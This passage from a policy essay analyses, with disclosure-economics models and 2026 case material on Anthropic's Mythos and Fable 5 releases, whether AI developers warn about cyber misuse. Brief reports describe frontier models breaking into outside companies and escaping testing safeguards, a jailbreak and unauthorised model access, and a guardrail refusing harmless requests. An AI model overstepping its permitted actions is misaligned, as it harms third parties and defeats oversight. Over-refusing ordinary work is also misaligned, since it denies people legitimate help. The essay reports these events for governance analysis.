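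This result does not require competition. Grossman proved it for a monopolist who deals with each customer once, a case he chose because it gives the seller the greatest incentive to mislead. A developer whose model no rival can match is in a similar position.

Some law is still necessary, because Grossman assumes that every statement is true. He distinguishes laws against lying from laws that require disclosure. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers some of the lies a frontier AI developer could tell. On this view, the state should punish false statements and leave it to outsiders to punish silence.

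### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed what happens if disclosure is not free. Let every developer that discloses lose an amount c, measured in the same units as its safety rating. A developer with safety s ends up with s − c if it discloses. Outsiders still rate the silent ones at t/2, so at the cut-off:

t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

If the cost of disclosure is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.2, and the least safe fifth of developers stay silent. Outsiders rate each of them at 0.1. A developer with a safety of 0.15 prefers that rating to disclosing, which would leave it with 0.05 after the cost. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses. Outsiders are right about the silent group on average, but they cannot tell a developer at 0.02 from one at 0.18. They have the most reason to want details about these developers' models.

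The cost also gives developers a shared interest in silence. Outsiders' ratings average 0.5 across all developers no matter who discloses, so disclosure imposes a cost on the group without making it look any safer.

The cost c covers losses that follow from disclosing at all, even when the news is fairly good. It excludes the embarrassment of a bad result, which the rating already includes. Charnock and colleagues list several such losses in their study of models that developers use internally. Disclosure can reveal a developer's methods and research strategy to competitors, and details of its safeguards can help an attacker evade them. News that a developer has moved much of its computing power to internal research could push rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues think developers can avoid most of these losses by publishing short summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators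 or trusted outsiders.

That seems right for test scores, which developers already publish for many models. A report of observed misuse is probably riskier to publish. To be convincing, it may have to explain how the developer caught the attackers, which could help other attackers avoid detection.

Silence can be more attractive when there are several developers. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) models several informed parties addressing the same audience. Under some conditions, if disclosure costs money, each party has less reason to disclose when it expects the others to reveal more. A silent party knows that the audience will think too badly of it, but it expects the others' information to partly correct that belief, so silence does less damage. The audience can end up worse off with more informed parties. If concealment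 costs money instead, disclosure by one party encourages the others to disclose. The discouraging effect should matter most for a danger that all frontier models share, because the public can then learn something about rivals' models from one developer's tests.

### Which claims outsiders can check

Unraveling also requires that outsiders can verify what a firm tells them. Grossman has in mind facts like the number of oranges in a box, as opposed to a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which is too vague to verify.

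Outsiders can verify a developer's score on a cyber test if they can rerun the test. A claim that safeguards are adequate is harder to verify. Verifying that nobody has misused a model is harder still, since outsiders would need the developer's logs and some reason to think that its monitors catch most misuse. A developer with excellent safeguards may therefore say little about them because it cannot easily prove how good they are. Outsiders who take that silence as an admission of weak safeguards would often be wrong.

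Grossman argues that when buyers cannot verify a product's quality but can see whether it breaks, the seller can offer a warranty, and buyers will assume the worst of any seller who offers less than a full one. In principle, a developer with strong safeguards could promise to pay for the damage from any attack committed with its model. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, while the chance of a cyberattack also depends on how many people attempt one and how well the victims defend themselves. The attack would also have to be traced to the model. A developer could therefore refuse to offer such a warranty for reasons unrelated to its safeguards.

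### Whether the developer knows anything

Buyers in the apple example know that the seller has counted the apples. Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that unraveling stops early if outsiders are unsure whether a firm has any information to disclose.

Suppose outsiders believe that half of all developers have not tested their models, and that these developers cannot prove it. Disclosure is free again. Developers that have tested disclose if their safety is above a cut-off t. Out of every 100 developers, the silent group then contains 50 that have not tested, with an average safety of 0.5, and 50t that have tested and are hiding the result, with an average of t/2. Outsiders rate a silent developer at the average of the whole group:

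(50 × 0.5 + 50t × t/2) / (50 + 50t) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t)

At the cut-off, this rating equals t, so t² + 2t − 1 = 0. The positive solution is t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

About 41% of developers that know how safe their models are stay silent, even though disclosure costs nothing and outsiders make no mistakes. If a developer knows its model has a safety of 0 and stays silent, outsiders rate it 0.41 because they can't distinguish it from a developer that never tested.

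Silence becomes rare only when outsiders have very little doubt that developers have tested. If u is the share of developers that outsiders believe have not tested, the same steps give a cut-off of √u / (1 + √u). When u is 10%, 24% of the developers that have tested stay silent, and when u is 1%, 9% still do.

Inconclusive tests have the same effect as missing ones. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose test sometimes produces no clear result announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Buyers cannot tell a bad result from an inconclusive one, so they rate the product somewhat too highly. Cyber evaluations are often inconclusive. A less forthcoming developer than OpenAI could have treated the unclear results for GPT-5.3-Codex as nothing to report.

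How much outsiders know about testing depends on the kind of warning. When a large developer releases a major model, outsiders can be fairly confident that it has run some cyber tests, because it promised to do so in its safety framework. They know much less about models that a developer uses only internally, and may not know that a particular model exists. Charnock and colleagues warn that large, unannounced internal deployments could account for a disproportionate share of a developer's risk. If a developer reports no misuse in a given month, outsiders cannot tell whether nobody misused the model, the monitors missed the misuse, or the developer kept it to itself.

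So the pressure to disclose is weakest where outsiders most depend on the developer. A law could strengthen it without dictating what the results must look like, by making developers say which tests they have run. Cutting the doubt about testing from 50% to 1% would, in Dye's model, cut the silent share of informed developers from 41% to 9%. (This takes the amount of testing as given, though a disclosure rule can also change the incentive to test.)

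### Cyberattacks that listed companies kept quiet about

Companies that suffer cyberattacks face a similar choice, because investors usually cannot see an attack. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, used such attacks to test Dye's model. They studied 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. They estimated the damage by comparing each company's share price with the market as a whole.

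| | Company disclosed the attack | Company withheld it and outsiders found it | Company called it immaterial after its discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 | 86 |
| Average severity, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 | 3.08 |
| Share price after three days | −0.33% | −1.47% | +0.27% |
| Share price after a month | −0.72% | −3.56% | +0.95% |

The withheld attacks lowered share prices about five times as much over a month as the disclosed ones. The average fall was 4.83% where companies had kept quiet for at least 14 days. Dye's model predicts this pattern, with companies disclosing milder bad news and hiding the worst.

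Amir and colleagues also estimate how suspicious investors must be before a company discloses an attack. In Dye's model, the largest loss a company will disclose equals the average withheld loss multiplied by the probability that a silent company is hiding something. They assume that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that maximum, so the maximum is twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44%. Dividing this by the average withheld loss of 3.56% gives about 40%. By this estimate, managers disclose an attack once investors think there is a 40% chance that one has happened.

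That figure is rough, because the average fall after a disclosed attack was too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The larger comparison is also uncertain, because investors may partly be punishing the concealment when it is discovered, although the study tries to separate this effect from the damage of the attack. The study also cannot include withheld attacks that remain secret, and if outsiders are more likely to notice severe attacks, the withheld group would look worse than withheld attacks are overall. On the severity index, which does not depend on share prices, the gap is modest and only weakly significant.

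On average, about 10 financial analysts followed the companies that kept quiet, compared with 14 for those that disclosed. The quiet companies had also reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Outside scrutiny seems to encourage disclosure, as the theory suggests. Journalists and researchers watch frontier developers closely, but they do not see the developers' account logs.

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of the study by the same three researchers, suggests that companies claim an attack was immaterial when they are probably withholding it for fear of lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically. It recommends that regulators consider stricter disclosure rules. But these companies already had to tell investors about material attacks. The study is therefore evidence against relying on unraveling, but also evidence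 that companies can easily stay silent when a mandate is vague about what they must disclose.

### Whether outsiders read silence as bad news

In both Verrecchia's and Dye's models, outsiders reason correctly about silent firms. Suppose instead that a share n of them infer nothing from silence and rate any silent developer at 0.5, while the rest still reason correctly. If a developer cares about its average rating and disclosure is free, the cut-off becomes n / (1 + n). When n is one half, a third of developers stay silent.

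*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in a laboratory whether people treat silence as bad news. One player chose whether to disclose private information, and the other then had to act, even if the first had stayed silent. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other players to react, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback.

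People need feedback to learn what silence usually means, which is a serious problem for AI. Volunteers in a laboratory can learn it within an hour. The public would have to watch many silent developers and later find out what each had known, which rarely happens. Professional buyers and regulators may learn faster than the volunteers did, but they also see few cases.

Supermarket sales show a similar pattern, with more at stake. Food companies in the United States could choose whether to print nutrition labels until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made them compulsory for most products. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared labels and checkout data for salad dressings before and after the change. When labelling was voluntary, every low-fat dressing already had a label but most of the fattier ones did not, so unraveling had begun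 and then stopped.

The unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat. Once labels became mandatory, the fattiest of them lost a significant share of their sales. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle, the new labels could hardly have driven them away. Labels are cheap to print and shoppers had reason to believe them, so neither cost nor distrust easily explains why producers stayed silent. Shoppers may not have thought about the missing labels, or may not have been able to tell a fairly fatty dressing from a very fatty one.

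Evidence from another labelling law suggests that compulsory warnings change behaviour when people learn something unexpected from them. *Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior* studies a large retailer where products with new warning labels reached the shelves at different times, weeks before the legal deadline. The labels reduced demand for breakfast cereals, especially among poorer shoppers, but the results for chocolates and cookies were inconclusive, probably because few people need a label to know that chocolate is unhealthy. A cyber warning about a general programming assistant might likewise change more minds than one about a tool sold for hacking tests.

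A shopper who distrusts an unlabelled bottle of salad dressing can buy another brand, but a hospital that might suffer an attack by someone using a frontier model is often not the model developer's customer, so it has no purchase to withhold. Even if the hospital correctly assumes the worst, its suspicion won't hurt the developer unless customers, investors or officials share it. The theory predicts that firms will disclose information to people who can reward or punish them, and the people who most need a warning about cyber misuse may not be among them.

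### When bad news about risk is good news about the product

High fat content does little to sell a salad dressing, but a dangerous cyber capability is also a sign of a good product. A model that can break into hardened systems is likely to be very good at programming and at finding flaws for defenders. When a developer says nothing, outsiders may therefore wonder whether it is hiding a dangerous model or a mediocre one.

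Suppose we vary the earlier example so that cyber capability, rather than safety, ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Half the developers care most about customers and want their models to seem highly capable, while the other half care most about regulators and want theirs to seem harmless. Outsiders cannot tell which kind a developer is. Disclosure is free, every developer has tested its models, and nobody is naive.

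Suppose outsiders rate a silent developer at m. A developer that wants to impress customers will disclose if its capability is above m, and one that wants to reassure regulators will disclose if it is below m. The silent group therefore consists of customer-minded developers between 0 and m, with an average of m/2, and regulator-minded ones between m and 1, with an average of (1 + m)/2. The two parts make up shares m and 1 − m of the group, so its overall average is:

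m × m/2 + (1 − m) × (1 + m)/2 = 1/2

Whatever value of m outsiders start with, the silent group averages 0.5, so outsiders must rate silent developers at 0.5. Half of all developers stay silent, and outsiders learn nothing from their silence, so they give a dangerous model and a weak one the same rating.

Real developers want to please both audiences, and outsiders often have some idea which matters more to them. A company that sells security tools probably wants a reputation for strong cyber skills, so its silence about a test suggests a poor score. A company that hopes to avoid new regulation may want to seem less capable. But one firm can have both motives at different times, for instance before a product launch and during a dispute with regulators.

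Silence is ambiguous mainly when it is about capability. Weak safeguards don't make a product more attractive to most customers, so a developer with good safeguards has no good reason to hide them. Silence about safeguards should therefore look more suspicious, but good safeguards are hard to prove, which weakens that inference. Observed misuse falls in between, because a report that spies chose a particular model might both advertise the model's power and expose the developer's failure to stop them. The public is thus likely to learn more from voluntary announcements about what models can do than about how well their developers control them.

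### What developers disclose when they can choose

Audits of AI companies measure voluntary disclosure directly, if roughly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for what they publish about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. That edition added new questions and new companies, so the fall does not prove that any one developer became more secretive.

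The range of scores is more informative, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney. If silence hurt developers as much as the simplest theory implies, companies would find it hard to sustain scores as low as 14. The large frontier developers scored in the middle, and the researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from leading. IBM's result shows that a company can publish nearly everything the index asks for, though a frontier developer may have more valuable secrets to protect. Most of the questions have little to do with cyber misuse, so the index measures general openness better than willingness to warn.

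The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, graded seven companies in the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as cyberterrorism and bioterrorism. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI did not.

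Both audits came before California's disclosure law took effect. Later audits of companies covered by that law measure legal compliance as well as voluntary disclosure. The 2025 results fit Dye's model better than the simple version of unraveling, because outsiders could not tell whether the four companies had run serious tests and disliked the results or had never run them.

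## What a developer gains and loses by warning first

In the theory of unraveling, a developer discloses its model's risks so that outsiders will not assume the worst. It might also want the reputation that comes from being seen to disclose them before its rivals do. This benefit is greatest while rivals are quiet, because a developer that warns after everyone else does not stand out.

### Where the returns and the costs come from

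Customers may rely more on a company that volunteers bad news about its product, and staff may prefer to work there. In June 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had strengthened its reputation for safety among the engineers it was trying to recruit.

A warning can also bring influence, since officials drafting rules will want to hear from the company that told them about the problem. It also advertises the model. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, shares of five security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, fell by 5% to 11%, according to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*. Investors presumably thought such a capable model would take business from these companies. A developer can also offer protection to customers alarmed by its warning, as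 OpenAI and Anthropic both do.

A developer that warns officials of a danger may face more scrutiny than a rival that kept quiet, and officials may restrict its product. It can lose sales if it holds the model back or if its safeguards interfere with legitimate work. Its warning also gives critics an argument for regulating it. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* used Anthropic's announcement to argue that governments should have the power to pause a release, because only the company's goodwill had kept Mythos off the market.

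Warning first can also expose a developer to liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that legal scholars have warned since 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A plaintiff usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a published warning is strong evidence that it was. The warning could also help a developer that can prove it took matching precautions. Developers clearly think about liability. OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, then retreated after a public backlash, while Anthropic lobbied against the bill.

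### The Mythos warning

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the fullest example of a developer warning first and facing the consequences. In late March 2026, the company was privately telling senior American officials that the unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The public found out by accident when Fortune obtained a draft blog post that Anthropic had exposed through what it called human error in its content management system, according to Gold and Lyngaas in *Anthropic’s next model could be a ‘watershed moment’ for cybersecurity*. In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would outpace defenders. Anthropic had therefore already written a public warning, and the leak released it early.

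The US government reacted before Anthropic announced anything. In the week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. AI Central reports that they discussed what to do if new models favoured attackers.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would keep Mythos Preview from general release and share it through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presents the programme as a way to secure critical software. Members could use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic gave access to twelve partners and about forty other organisations, and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. The partners included Amazon, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, and Anthropic's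 competitors Google and Microsoft. Logan Graham of Anthropic told CNN, "We did not feel comfortable releasing this generally" (Lyngaas, 2026, *Anthropic's latest AI model could let hackers carry out attacks*). Security experts disputed some of the company's claims about the model, but its customers and the government acted on them.

Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, reportedly called urgent meetings with large banks to check that they were preparing for a new kind of cyberattack. Forecast International's *Anthropic’s “Mythos” Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* treats the meetings as modest evidence that the danger was real, but notes that outsiders did not know whether officials had seen more than the public had. JPMorgan Chase's head of security, quoted by ASIS International, said the bank would take "a rigorous, independent approach" to deciding how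 to proceed.

OpenAI's response was less of a reaction than it first appeared. Days after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small group of partners, but OpenAI had been running a similar programme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, since February. Axios also corrected its initial claim that OpenAI would closely imitate Anthropic by limiting the release of its next model. OpenAI then released its next flagship, GPT-5.5, to all customers and relied on safeguards to stop misuse.

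*Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) compares the two approaches and argues that the White House chose to "crack down on the cautious one", Anthropic. Around the start of May, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 companies. The White House made no such objection to GPT-5.5, although the UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5 might be better than Mythos at cyber tasks.

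Anthropic eventually got its expansion. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join and that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. At about the same time, President Trump signed an executive order allowing developers to volunteer their most advanced models for up to a month of government vetting before release.

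### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards for general use. If a user asked about a sensitive cyber or biological subject, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic also offered a much smaller group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed.

On 12 June, within days of the launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

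The letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the information came from a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* notes a second reported reason, that unauthorised people had gained access to Anthropic's restricted models.

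Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. In the demonstration the company had reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had told customers at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It complied with the order, but argued that the same standard would stop every frontier developer from releasing new models. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

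The restrictions lasted 18 days. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had promised to address the models' security risks and work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic also added a guardrail that would refuse some harmless requests.

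Anthropic then became more open about jailbreaks, but only cyber ones. It set up a channel for anyone to report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and published a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its programme for jailbreaks that could help people make weapons of mass destruction stayed closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference came from outside pressure, since the weapons risk was no less severe.

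### Which consequences came from the warning

Between March and June, Anthropic warned people about Mythos, withheld it, and then released a closely related model with safeguards. Each step had its own consequences.

| Consequence for Anthropic | Gain or loss | Link to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials consulted the company and alerted the banks | Gain in influence | Strong. The meetings were about the danger Anthropic had described |
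| About 200 organisations joined Glasswing | Gain | Strong, though Anthropic subsidised their use of the model |
| A better name among engineers | Gain | Weak. Semafor credits the fights with the White House, including one over autonomous weapons |
| No general sales of Mythos Preview | Loss | Weak. Anthropic could have withheld the model without saying why |
| White House opposition to 70 more users | Loss | Fairly strong. Officials were limiting access to a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release |
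| Complaints about refusals and data storage | Loss | Weak. They concerned Fable's safeguards |
| The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | Loss | None. It came in March, out of a dispute over military use |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days | Loss | Indirect at most |

Some events from the same weeks were not effects of the warning, including an arrangement among rival developers to share intelligence. AI Central writes that the launch prompted the arrangement, but also that Bloomberg had reported it the day before the launch and that its purpose was to catch Chinese developers copying American models.

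The suspension is the most important loss and the hardest to attribute. There is a reasonable case for blaming the warning. Officials had heard for two months that models of this class were exceptionally dangerous, so they treated a jailbreak they might otherwise have ignored as a matter of national security. Glasswing had also added to their alarm. The day before the order, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into almost all of America's classified systems within hours. He was referring to tests that intelligence agencies had run with Anthropic through Glasswing. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports an official's later, milder account that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them.

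But the reported reasons for the order were the jailbreak and the unauthorised access, and either could have happened even if Anthropic had said nothing publicly about Mythos. The company was also already on bad terms with the administration, and The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* presents the Pentagon dispute as background to the order. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to approved partners, which suggests officials had become worried about capable models in general.

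OpenAI began issuing its own warnings in December 2025, so it isn't a good example of a silent rival either. In the spring, the two companies differed in how widely they released their models and how well they got on with the White House. The case shows that a developer can warn first and still suffer badly, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have avoided the suspension by keeping quiet.

### A game between two developers

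Much of what a developer gains or loses depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two developers, A and B, both know that their models could help attackers, and each must decide whether to warn without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are illustrative and count only effects on the two firms, not on anyone a warning would protect.

| | B stays silent | B warns |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −2, B gets −1 |
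| **A warns** | A gets −1, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

In this example, a firm that warns loses 1 whatever the other firm does. A firm that stays silent loses nothing if the other is also silent, but loses 2 if the other warns, because customers and officials will then ask what the silent firm is hiding.

A does best by matching what it expects B to do. If B stays silent, silence gives A 0 rather than −1, and if B warns, warning gives A −1 rather than −2. The same goes for B. There are therefore two stable outcomes, both firms warning or both staying silent, in which neither firm can do better by changing its own choice alone. Both firms prefer joint silence, which gives each of them 0 rather than −1, so the public gets its warnings only if the firms settle on the outcome they like less.

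Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will warn with probability p, A averages −2p by staying silent and gets −1 by warning, so A warns if p is above one half.

This version gives no value to the moral high ground, because a firm does no better by warning alone than when its rival also warns. To include that value, let c be what a firm loses by warning, g the extra it gains if it is the only one to warn, and d what it loses by staying silent while its rival warns. A firm will then warn if its rival is silent and g is greater than c, or if its rival has warned and d is greater than c.

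| Values | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| c = 1, g = 0, d = 2 | Both warn or both stay silent |
| c = 1, g = 2, d = 2 | Both warn |
| c = 3, g = 0, d = 2 | Both stay silent |
| c = 1, g = 2, d = 0.5 | One warns and the other stays silent |

With the second set of values, each firm warns whatever the other does, because a firm that warned alone would come out ahead by 1. When both warn, neither gains a reputational advantage and each ends up with −1, but the public benefits greatly. With the third set, each firm stays silent whatever the other does, because warning hurts a firm more than the suspicion it would face for staying quiet. Heavy restrictions on anyone who warns could produce that situation.

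Only the last set gives a lasting advantage to the firm that warns first. That firm gains 1, while its rival loses 0.5 by staying silent but would lose more by warning too. This could happen if customers admire the first firm to warn but hardly punish the others.

The Mythos case suggests that a firm may attract extra scrutiny if it warns alone. We can include this in the original game by subtracting s from that firm's payoff. Joint warning remains stable, because neither firm loses s when both warn, but A will now warn only if p is above (1 + s) / (2 + s). If s is 1, A must think it more than two-thirds likely that B will warn too.

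Suppose instead that officials respond to any warning by restricting both firms, as they arguably did when they turned to GPT-5.6. A's threshold is the same, except that s is now A's loss from the restriction. But B also loses when A warns, so each firm has a reason to discourage the other from warning.

A mandate changes the game by penalising silence. In the original version, an expected penalty above 1 makes warning the better choice whatever the rival does, so joint silence is no longer stable. A smaller penalty can still help. With a penalty of 0.5, A will warn once p is above one quarter, though both firms may still stay silent if each is confident that the other will stay silent too.

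The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the authorities detect one violation in ten, the fine must be more than ten times what a warning costs to deter a developer from staying silent. California's maximum of $1 million per violation looks tiny by this measure. The blogger thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Any real deterrent would have to come from the embarrassment of breaking the law, or from how customers and other regulators responded.

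If a mandate works, no developer is alone in warning of cyber misuse. A developer that expects to gain more from looking more responsible than its rivals than it loses to scrutiny would therefore prefer to keep warnings voluntary. One that would warn anyway, but fears that officials will single it out, has good reason to want its rivals under the same rule.

### Whether rivals waited to see what happened to Anthropic

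Since a firm's choice depends so much on what it expects, a cautious developer might wait to see what happens to another that warns first. There is little evidence that Anthropic's rivals did this after Mythos, holding back until they could see how Washington treated Anthropic. OpenAI, the rival whose conduct is best known, had issued its own warnings before Anthropic's. It announced its concerns about Astra in August, five weeks after the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, which would fit a policy of waiting. But OpenAI said it had reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before, so it would have had nothing to hold back earlier. Other developers' silence could mean that they were waiting, but it could equally mean that their models were weaker or that they had no interest in warning anyone.

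In a better-documented case from July, the order was reversed, though the companies were reporting incidents rather than warning of misuse. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's admission on 21 July about the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own records, and that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies since April. Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that some security experts thought the free publicity for OpenAI had given Anthropic an opening to discuss its own mistakes. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

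Anthropic says it didn't know about the break-ins until it looked. If that is true, it wasn't withholding the news. OpenAI's admission may have made silence riskier for Anthropic, since anyone could now ask whether the same thing had happened there. It also showed that a company could admit a serious intrusion and survive.

### What the share offerings change

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), and its newest product went off the market 11 days later. Semafor remarked that it is hard to take a company public at nearly $1 trillion when a key product is unavailable. A restriction does more damage to a company that is approaching an IPO, so the company has more to lose by giving a warning that might lead to a restriction.

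The companies also had to reassure investors and governments at the same time. On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic, which was closer to listing, promoted new versions of Fable and Mythos that would obstruct some users much less, with about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* predicted that both companies would keep alternating between optimism and caution. Anthropic's customers had been complaining about refusals since June, which was reason enough to relax the safeguards, so the timing is only limited evidence that a coming IPO makes a developer talk less about danger.

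But securities law gives a company that is about to list a strong motive to mention every risk, because investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out a material one. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, has a risk section of 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The section warns that people could use Anthropic's models for cyberattacks and that its safeguards may fail. It gives the example of the Chinese espionage campaign that the company detected in September 2025 (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

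These warnings are written for investors, and a hospital would learn little from them about what to defend against. Their length is also a poor guide to how candid they are. Thezvi, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety to make the company sound as normal as possible. Reuters saw danger as part of the sales pitch. Its article, which The Business Times ran as *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, describes the company as repeatedly arguing that it must build more powerful AI to make AI safer.

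Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum in any IPO. The shares closed 17.1% above the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). This is weak evidence that investors rewarded openness about risk. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company that the public could buy shares in, and one analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) attributed some of the demand to investors' fear of missing out.

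As a listed company, Anthropic is now subject to the SEC's rule on material cyber incidents, as OpenAI will be if it lists in 2027. Anthropic's share price can also fall within minutes of a warning, which could make its managers hesitate to give one. The listing has not deterred them so far. On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against hacking. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the delay could grow if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic may be freer to do this than most listed companies because its founders hold a special class of share that, on thezvi's reading, will let them largely run the company for as long as they stay.

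## Whether a developer's own warning can be believed

Anthropic's warning about Mythos brought it partners and the attention of senior officials, which is a reason to be wary of what it said. A developer that benefits from alarm has a motive to exaggerate, and most outsiders cannot inspect a model it has withheld. How much they should believe the developer depends on how badly a false warning would hurt it and how accurate earlier warnings have proved.

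### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, even when it is false. Cheap talk can still be informative. For example, a driver can believe a passenger who shouts that the car in front has stopped, because a crash would hurt them both. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that the further the speaker's interests are from the listener's, the less the listener can learn from cheap talk.

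A costly signal is an action that would not be worth taking if the claim behind it were false. In Michael Spence's classic 1973 example, a degree can show an employer that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it much harder to finish. A burdensome action supports a claim only if it would burden a bluffer more than it burdens someone telling the truth.

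An unsupported warning about cyber misuse gives the public little reason to believe it, because a developer risks little by making a false one. California's ban on misleading statements exempts reasonable ones made in good faith, and a prediction about future attackers is hard to prove dishonest. Thallam (2026) points out in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that an engineer can sincerely believe a new model is a remarkable threat, and that nobody can prove or refute the claim beforehand.

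Withholding a model looks like a costly signal because the developer gives up revenue, but the net cost depends on whether its warning is true. Suppose two developers both say their models are too dangerous to sell. The honest one has a powerful model that would earn 10 over the next few months. Attackers would also use it, which would cost the developer 8 in lawsuits, restrictions and lost trust, so withholding it costs only 2. The other developer is exaggerating about an ordinary model that would earn 5 and help no attackers, so withholding it costs 5. Each developer withholds its model if being believed is worth more than that cost.

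| Cost to the honest developer | Cost to the exaggerating developer | Value of being believed | Who withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
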